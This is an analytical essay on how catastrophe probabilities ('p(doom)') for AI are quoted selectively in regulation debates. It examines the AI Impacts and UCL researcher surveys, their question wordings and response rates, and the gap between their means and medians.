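# How supporters and opponents of AI regulation choose which catastrophe probabilities to quote

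## What a catastrophe probability leaves out, and when quoting one is selective

A catastrophe probability, informally called "p(doom)" (short for "the probability of doom"), is a person's or group's stated chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a specified disaster. These figures vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Campaigners, politicians and journalists quote such figures when they argue about whether governments should regulate advanced AI, and anyone who wants a high or low number can easily find one.

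Some of the spread in estimates reflects real disagreement about where AI is heading, but a lot of it comes from the exact question people answered and how someone later reduced their answers to one number. People who quote the number seldom mention those details.

### Who argues over the number, and why

Supporters of regulation want binding rules on advanced AI because they fear a catastrophe. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) writes, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Opponents of regulation include accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Isaac King complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that they commonly respond to talk of p(doom) by calling it a made-up number. Present-harm critics think the extinction debate distracts from damage that AI is already doing. One such critic, Shendruk (2026), calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in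 *Stop trusting the extinction math* and points to an 86-year-old woman who lost almost $1 million to a deepfake scam.

Accelerationists and present-harm critics can sound identical when they discuss catastrophe probabilities, but they disagree about policy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru dismisses the extinction talk, but in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she wants existing laws to hold AI companies liable and accuses the companies of seeking rules that suit themselves. Counting her as an opponent of regulation because she rejects the figures would reverse her position. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) already distinguished people worried about far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day.

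Catastrophe probabilities matter in this dispute because expected loss is the probability of a disaster times the size of the loss. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected loss is huge even when the probability is small. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, counting only people now alive. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and notes that exposure could at most include every human life until the sun burns out.

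When the possible loss is so large, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify regulation, and many people object to this reasoning. A commenter under King's essay recalls that many had dismissed it as "mathematical blackmail", and thinks the discussion changed because of the claim that the chance of disaster is not minuscule. Supporters of regulation therefore have a reason to show that the probability is well above zero, while opponents have a reason to show that it is tiny or that nobody can put a number on it.

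A probability can also affect policy by crossing a threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. An estimate of "at least 10%" is therefore stronger support for mandatory mitigation than one of "at least 8%". But the time period matters as much as the percentage. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2026, is about 0.7% for any five-year period.

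Economists have built the multiplication into formal models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a planner would pay to reduce the probability to zero. The amount depends on the starting probability, and the paper's illustrative scenarios use published guesses from a list on the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

### Six choices behind every figure

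A catastrophe probability can leave out which event it refers to. Scribner notes that "doom" means extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Extinction is the death of every human being. Severe disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, which people may survive; Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, allow that they might even prosper. Forecasting studies often use a third event, global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a panel survey of May and June 2026, defines it as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start.

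Global catastrophe, human extinction and severe disempowerment overlap but are not the same. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily either of the other two. Handing power to machines could be severe disempowerment even if nobody died. A consistent person must give "extinction or severe disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone, because the first includes the second. Loose wording makes these events harder to tell apart. Benthall quotes one AI researcher's phrase, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and asks what outcomes would be *similarly* bad.

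The probability depends heavily on which event experts are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 1% to 5% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, depending on how fast AI progresses. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same year.

A catastrophe probability also depends on its time limit. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, would fix vague predictions by tying them to something measurable and setting a deadline. In a project Tetlock works on, AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extending the deadline by twenty years raises the upper limit tenfold for the same event. In casual use, people often leave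 the deadline out. King found people using "p(doom)" for the next five to ten years and for the next 80 to 200, and reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any point in the indefinite future.

A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes something else happens first. The institute's panel produced several. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is merely a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10% by 2100. The same experts were forecasting the same kind of event, yet the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is 125 times the slow-progress figure for 2030. None of these figures is the overall chance of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely each scenario is. A forecaster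 who accepted the two figures for 2100, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6%.

Some conditions are easy to miss because they concern what people will do about the danger. One of the best-known estimates is the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for this century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that this figure already assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk, and that it would probably be far higher without one. Quoting 10% as the risk if nobody acts therefore misstates Ord's view.

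The probability also depends on who answered. Many studies put the same question to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. It is an open question whether that skill carries over to forecasts for the year 2100. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, a little above the experts, and the median member of the general public gave 35%.

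Quoting a probability without its date can also mislead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Joseph Carlsmith worked out a probability of catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 he had added a note saying that his estimates had shifted and his overall figure was now above 10%. Anyone who quotes the original number as Carlsmith's view is quoting a view he gave up within about a year. The date matters even if nobody changes their mind, because "within the next decade" covers different years depending on when someone said it.

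The remaining choice is how to turn many answers into one figure, and here a small example does better than a description.

### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 97 percent.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 160 divided by 10, or 16%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. With ten answers, it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. A threshold share is the percentage of respondents whose answer reaches a chosen level. Four of the ten respondents, or 40%, gave at least 10%. Only 20% gave more than 10%, because two people answered exactly 10%.

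One of the ten people said 97%, which accounts for 9.7 of the 16 percentage points in the mean. The mean of the other nine answers is 7%. If that person had said 50%, the mean would have been 11.3% and the median would not have changed.

All of the following sentences are true of these ten people:

- On average, experts put the chance of extinction at 16%.
- The median expert puts the chance of extinction at 5%.
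- Four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction.
- Only one expert in five puts the chance of extinction above 10%.
- Most experts put the chance of extinction at 5% or lower.

Although both figures describe the same survey, a reader who saw the 16% and later read that "most experts put it at 5% or lower" would reasonably assume that they came from two surveys and that one was wrong. The data in this example are invented, but the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap.

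Quoting the mean instead of the median doesn't seem misleading in itself, because the appropriate figure depends on the claim it is supposed to support. Someone who is calculating an expected loss and is unsure which of the ten people to believe has a decent reason to average their answers, since the person who said 97 might be right. The median describes the person in the middle and barely reflects how worried the most worried people are.

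### When quotation becomes selective

Selective citation here means quoting a correct figure while leaving out equally available figures, or the question the figure answers, when including them would weaken the conclusion. Researchers who study scientific references use the term more broadly. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* defines it as any unrepresentative choice of works that depends on some characteristic of those works, and calls it citation bias when that characteristic is the works' results. Quoting catastrophe probabilities to suit an argument most resembles citation bias.

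The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, which rules on complaints about public figures' use of statistics, draws much the same line. Its *A new definition* describes a misleading claim as an accurate statement that the wider evidence would not support. In its example, interest rates fell from March to April but were still higher than in January. Saying that rates fell from March to April is correct, but saying that they "are falling" could mislead, and saying that they are at an all-time low is wrong.

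Quoting a catastrophe probability is selective if another figure from the same source was equally available and adding it would weaken the conclusion. In its guide to statistics on social media, the Royal Statistical Society similarly suggests that readers ask whether other figures support a different conclusion.

The same number can be selective in one claim and fair in another, as the ten experts' estimates show. "The expert view is a 16% chance of extinction, so we need a treaty" is selective because it omits the available median of 5%, which makes 16% look much less like a shared view. "The median is only 5%, so experts are not worried" is also selective, because it omits that four of the ten gave at least 10%. "A minority of experts think the danger is grave" is fair when backed by the two who gave more than 10%, because adding the median would not weaken it.

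Quoting the institute's 10% without the question's condition, "if progress is rapid", also fails the test, even though the figure is exact. So does quoting only one end of a range, such as "25%" when the person said "10 to 25%". In an earlier case about differing prevalence rates, OSR's *Misleadingness* similarly judged it selective to use upper-bound estimates when a range or a central estimate would have served.

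Misquoting a probability is different from quoting one selectively, because a misquotation gets the figure or its terms wrong. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes this accurately but a few lines later restates it as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. This looks like a slip, since the essay's argument doesn't depend on the shorter deadline.

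A writer can honestly emphasize one figure and omit another without misleading readers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the mean from a survey of AI researchers, about 14%, but not the median, which was 5%. Its point is that estimates range from 0 to nearly 100%, and including the median would not weaken that point.

It is harder to tell whether someone left out contrary evidence on purpose or didn't know about it. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* looked at reviews of whether fat-controlled diets help people who already have heart disease. Reviewers who judged the trials favourable overwhelmingly cited only supportive data. They had either ignored the contrary trials or not known about them, and a reader can't tell which. People can also forget to mention results they know about. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop admits in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*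 that for a year or two her talks on children's language disorders left out a twin study that contradicted her view, although she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well. She had trouble remembering results that didn't fit her clear view of the subject.

This is why the test is limited to figures from the same source. An advocate who took 16% from a table with 5% in the next column could see both figures. If the advocate took it from a news story that printed only the mean, the journalist made the selection. OSR stopped trying to judge intentions because they were hard to establish and judging them was likely to start needless quarrels. The same restraint makes sense here and would also suit disclosure rules, since anyone can check which figures were in the table without guessing why someone quoted one of them.

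## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability

Newspaper figures for what AI researchers think the chance of extinction is often come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the surveys with various partners in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led all four. Each survey with published results has more than one correct figure. A writer using only the 2023 results could correctly report 5%, 9%, 14%, 16% or 19% as "the researchers' estimate".

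### Who answered, and for how much

AI Impacts chose people for their publications rather than for forecasting skill. The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded. For 2022, AI Impacts and another survey team randomly divided the authors from the same two conferences between them. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people and received 738 responses (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked.

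| Survey | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The full 2023 results appeared first in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) and then, in October 2025, in a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Both are titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

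The published response rates, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, include people who answered only part of the survey. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, which would make the rate 18%, and 2,650 finished it, which would make it 14%. In 2022, 536 of the 738 respondents finished, or 13% of those contacted. If only finished surveys count, the 2023 survey had a slightly higher response rate than the 2022 one, although its published rate is lower.

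The survey teams paid respondents, offering an unspecified reward in 2016 and usually $50 in 2022. A commenter on a post by Grace (2023) guessed that the money had made little difference to the 2022 response rate. The 2023 team tested this by offering $50 to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

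The 2022 questionnaire took about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts asked only for people's "current best guesses" in the introduction. The catastrophe probability was one of many answers, so most respondents probably spent little time on it.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions. It also gives different versions of the same question to different random groups, to see how much the wording matters. Because the groups are random, each should resemble the respondents as a whole. However, a particular figure is rarely based on answers from all the participants. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but no version of its extinction question had more than 1,321 answers, so it would be wrong to write that "2,778 researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%."

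### Four questions about the worst outcome

Every respondent in 2023 got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers are therefore conditional forecasts with no deadline. The "e.g." also leaves respondents to decide what else counts as extremely bad.

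The 2016 survey had only this question about catastrophe. Grace later found it ambiguous, and she explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that she therefore added two questions that ask about extinction explicitly. The 2023 team added one more. Each respondent in 2023 got one of the three, and all three ask for the probability of the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in what comes before or after it:

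- The general wording asks about "future AI advances" causing this outcome.
- The loss-of-control wording asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The 100-year wording is the general wording with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

The 2023 results for all four questions, from the tables and text of Grace and colleagues, were as follows.

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
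|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year wording | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The preprint's abstract includes none of the means or medians in this table. Its only figure for all respondents on outcomes as bad as extinction is that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A journalist who read only the abstract would probably write "up to half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance", which is correct, but would have no reason to suspect that the typical answer was 5%.

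Some figures are also hard to trace to a specific question. "An average of 14%" could be the mean answer to the 2023 question with the 100-year wording or to the 2022 question about an "extremely bad" outcome. Unlike the 2023 question, the 2022 question set no deadline and assumed that machines would eventually outdo people at everything.

In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability that humanity would be ended or disempowered was 10% when the question specified losing control of AI, but 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. In 2022 Grace thought the gap might be chance, since different people had answered each version and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, which leads people to judge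 a specific, typical-sounding story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 2023 results, where the means differ by 3.2 percentage points. That is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a purely random difference), and random assignment would seldom produce a gap that large.

The "extremely bad" question covers extinction and any other disaster of that order, so its average should be the highest of the four, but it is the lowest. The question's format seems the most likely reason. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes have less to give to each than respondents who consider a single outcome. Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

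### "At least 10%" or "more than 10%"

Grace and colleagues describe the 10% threshold in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that respondents gave "at least a 10% chance". In the discussion of the three extinction questions, they write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance". The journal article has the same discrepancy, so it remained after peer review. As with the ten invented answers, the descriptions differ in whether they include people who answered exactly 10%. That group could be large, because people who guess probabilities tend to pick round numbers.

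For the loss-of-control wording, the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%, because the median answer was 10%. If 51.4% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher. A chart of all the shares also has the label "10% or higher", which suggests that "at least" is correct for all of them.

The published tables give only a rough bound on how many people answered more than 10%. For the general wording, the interquartile range (the gap between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking) is 19 percentage points. The upper of those two answers must then be at least 19%, so about a quarter of respondents or more gave 19% or higher. The share above 10% therefore lies between roughly 25% and 47%, and the "nearly half" in "Nearly half of AI researchers see a greater than 10% chance" could be almost double the true share. AI Impacts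 has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could count the exact share.

A more striking figure in both versions of the paper is probably a mistake. Among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% reportedly gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought about it little. But another table gives the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The figure for an *extremely good* outcome has the reverse problem, since only 41% of the first group reportedly answered above 10%, although their median was 15%. Both contradictions disappear if the 71% and the 41% were swapped. The first group would then be only a little more worried than the second, 41% against 34%, which also fits Grace's later description of their answers as "similar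 and somewhat higher".

The mix-up matters because supporters of regulation would want to quote a figure like "71% of the researchers who have studied the question." Grace and colleagues themselves cite the supposed difference when they argue that experience with unlikely events doesn't make people less worried about AI.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

People who want a high number from these surveys usually have the mean available, and people who want a low one have the median.

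Averaging suits a decision-maker who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. If *n* respondents give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the decision-maker's own probability should be the mean, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. If the disaster would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss is *L* times the mean. Averaging also requires the loss to be proportional to the risk, so that a rise from 1% to 2% is exactly as bad as a rise from 50% to 51%.

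The median can be a very poor guide to risk. If six of ten engineers say a bridge is perfectly safe and four say it has a 50% chance of collapsing today, the median estimate is 0%, but nobody sensible would drive across. The mean, 20%, is a much better guide because it reflects the possibility that the four are right.

Several hundred respondents may not all be equally credible, however. The most extreme answers have by far the most influence on the mean, and they are also the most likely to come from people who misread the question. When Grace and colleagues asked what had driven past progress in AI, they found more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected misunderstandings. If just 3% of the people who got the general wording accidentally typed 100 when they meant a small number, the mean would rise by nearly three points and the median would hardly move. Nobody has shown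 that this happened with the extinction questions.

A small group of respondents accounts for much of the mean answer to the 2022 "extremely bad" question. In her 2023 post, Grace reports that 9% of respondents gave that outcome a probability of at least 50%, which contributes at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean. A reader who considers these respondents confused, rather than well informed, has reason to prefer a figure lower than 14%.

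The median is the right figure for a claim about the typical researcher. A median of 5% would stay the same even if everyone who answered above 5% had answered 99%, so it resists mistakes and protest answers but also doesn't reflect real changes among the most worried. On the "extremely bad" question, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the share of people who gave at least 50% rose from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022. The mean went from 9% to 14% and back to 9% over the three surveys.

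Because respondents prefer round numbers, a small change in their answers can also move the median a lot. With the general wording, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, just under half, so the median was 5%. With the loss-of-control wording, 51% did, so the median was 10%. Saying that the risk doubles when the question is about losing control would therefore exaggerate a fairly small difference in opinion. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, describe it better.

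Another candidate is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers. It suits estimates that differ by factors instead of by a few points. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 100, whereas the ordinary mean is about 1 in 20 and depends almost entirely on the first answer. However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. In 2022 a quarter of the respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome 0%, so its geometric mean is 0% whatever the others said.

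Replacing each zero with a tiny number doesn't fix the geometric mean, because with these data the result would depend mostly on which number the analyst chose. If a quarter of the answers are zeros, treating them as 0.0001% instead of 0.1% divides the result by about 5.6. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% really stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but she points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean.

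A threshold share, the percentage of respondents who gave at least a certain probability, best supports a claim about how widespread concern is, especially when reported for more than one threshold. On the 2023 "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. These shares describe the disagreement better than the mean and the median together, and they make it difficult to claim either that researchers expect catastrophe or that almost none of them take it seriously.

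### Did the worried people answer and the others stay away?

The usual criticism of the surveys is that about 85% of the people invited didn't take part. Grace replies to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It has no date, but she describes the journal article of October 2025 as "just published", so she must have written it in late 2025.

Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers from University College London had a response rate of 4%. This is a fair defence of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently. If respondents to the general wording averaged 16.2% and everyone else would have averaged half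 that, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9%.

Grace has better evidence on whether the topic of extinction put unworried people off the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and Grace thinks many of them had probably gone before they reached that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% continued to the end. If talk of extinction had been annoying unworried people into leaving, more of them should have dropped out along the way. Grace also works through a pessimistic case in which the least worried people account for all the dropouts and all the skipped answers, and the median estimate of the probability of extinction is still 5%.

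The low dropout rate in the 2023 survey can be used to defend that year's figures, but not those from 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish. Grace describes the surveys as very similar apart from some added questions and the wider invitation list, but they also differed in dropout.

Grace also checked whether people with a special interest in AI risk had pushed up the numbers. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. It therefore seems unlikely that people especially worried about AI produced that result. Grace acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the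 results much.

I expect it is harder to rule out the opposite kind of selection, in which researchers who find the subject silly ignore any email about the future of AI.

Grace knows of a few people who declined to take part because of their views. When AI Impacts gave non-respondents a quick way to explain why in 2024, only 12 did. Two of them said they partly wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve answers out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common that attitude is.

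The team also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about them. People in industry, women and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were underrepresented, at between 61% and 69% of the expected level, and researchers in Asia were slightly underrepresented. Correcting for these differences wouldn't push the results in one direction. More respondents from Asia would have raised the figures, because people who took their first degree there had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who took it in Europe or North America. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, and respondents in academia and industry had the same median.

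AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on the answers. That is true when seniority is measured by citations, since 56% of researchers with over 10,000 citations gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share fell further, to 48%, among researchers with at least 20 years in their field, so the median of that group must have been below 5%. An opponent of regulation could accurately write that the typical veteran puts the chance below 5%, though the gap between 48% and 58% is modest.

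Some critics also suspect that the surveys are meant to please their funders, who include Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

### "Only 149 people answered"

Of the 738 respondents in 2022, 149 answered the general wording of the question and 162 answered the loss-of-control wording. Critics have taken this to mean that most researchers refused to answer, or that the result is based on very few people.

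Grace replies that nearly everyone answered some version of the question. That was true in 2023, when 97% of respondents answered the "extremely bad" question and 95% answered one of the three extinction wordings. It was not true of the extinction wordings in 2022, because AI Impacts put them to only a subset of the 738 respondents. Fewer people answered those wordings because of the survey's design, not refusals, but the 2022 extinction figures still can't be attributed to all 738.

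A random sample of 149 respondents is enough for a decent estimate of how all the respondents would have answered. In 2022, the mean for the general wording was 15.7%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. A year later, 1,321 people answered the same question and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 5% both times. The means for the loss-of-control wording were also close, at 20.5% and 19.4%. Because the larger survey produced similar results, the small numbers in 2022 are no longer much of an objection.

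Answers to the "extremely bad" question were less stable. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys, and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A writer could cite those figures to show that researchers were becoming less worried, or cite the extinction questions from the same two surveys to show that their fears were holding steady. In another team's 2019 survey, which had 524 participants, the median answer to a similar question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

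### Extinction or disempowerment?

All three extinction wordings combine the death of everyone with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace deliberately chose this to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive, so nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 5% or the 16.2% refers to extinction. A respondent who saw a 20% chance of permanent machine rule and no chance of extinction would have answered 20%, as would a respondent who believed the reverse.

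Grace concedes this objection more fully than any other. She writes in the FAQ that summarizing the results as "risk of extinction" can mislead if many participants had other catastrophes in mind. She sees some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of what they meant. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

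However, the surveys' own publications encourage this simplification. Grace and colleagues present the three questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the results page lists them under "Human extinction". In her 2022 post, Grace called the result for the general wording the "median chance of human extinction from AI in general" and gave the full wording in a note. A journalist who writes "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" may have taken the phrase "human extinction" from the heading.

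The shortened version helps supporters of regulation, since extinction sounds worse than disempowerment and is easier to picture. The short phrase "extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control" would restore the missing meaning accurately enough for a newspaper.

### What a researcher's guess is worth

A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no sound method for predicting any of this. Grace and colleagues largely agree that the answers are unreliable as forecasts. Their best evidence comes from questions about timing. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The forecasts are about 70 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same.

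Grace defends asking anyway. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey of researchers can test that claim even if their beliefs are wrong. She also argues that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The first argument is stronger, because the surveys show that more than a few eccentrics are concerned but can't show whether 5% is closer to the truth than 0.5% or 50%.

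Some critics doubt that respondents meant 5%. People who rarely deal with small probabilities might write "5%" for something they consider next to impossible, and in an experiment on question format, people gave far lower estimates when the question included examples of rare events. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or much more, and those answers can hardly all be clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Her argument seems right for the people who gave high answers, though a different format might still have led them to think differently.

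### The age of the answers

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in June 2026 the FAQ still listed its results as coming "soon". Unless they have appeared since, the newest AI Impacts figures available in 2026 come from answers given in October 2023. They look newer when cited from the journal article, which is dated 2025.

Opinions about AI can change a lot in three years. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only about fourteen months apart, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell over the same period, even though researchers expected faster progress. Nobody can tell from the old answers whether researchers would give higher or lower probabilities today.

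## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% "prioritise existential risks". In its latest published survey, conducted about eight months earlier, AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

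Both findings could be true of the same people. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI ends humanity may still worry more about misinformation, and would then be counted under misinformation in the UCL results.

### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL team found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team gathered 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

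| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their top worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. Grace's figure of 4% for the same survey counts only the people included in the analysis. If only completed surveys count, the rate was 5.3% for the UCL survey and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The usual objection to the AI Impacts figures, that most of the people invited did not respond, therefore applies even more to the UCL survey's 3%.

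The two surveys also reached somewhat different people. AI Impacts invited authors from a few leading venues, whereas the UCL list covered any co-author of a paper in the four categories, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The difference in respondents may explain some of the gap between the results, but the survey questions are too dissimilar to tell how much.

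### What the 3% counts

One UCL researcher sorted a tenth of the written answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and sorted all the answers by hand, putting some in two or three. Malicious use was the most common category, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

Existential risk had 3.4%, but the team had separate categories for several closely related worries.

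| Category | What the team put in it | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under human control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% | 74 |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% | 59 |
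| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% | 37 |

A broad count could reach at most 12%, the sum of these shares. It would be lower if some answers belonged to several categories, and as low as 4% if every answer in the smaller categories was also in "alignment and control".

The true figure is probably near the top of that range. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate shares for those worries add up to 26.8%, so counting answers that mentioned more than one of them only once lowers the total by only about 7%. If the safety categories overlap to a similar degree, the broad count would be about 11%.

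How marginal existential risk looks depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk missed the top ten. But with 51 categories, the average share is about 2.7%, and existential risk is slightly above that. A combined safety category would have come first at 11%, just ahead of malicious use. That ranking would be unfair too, because the worries about misuse also belong together, and their combined share is more than twice that of safety.

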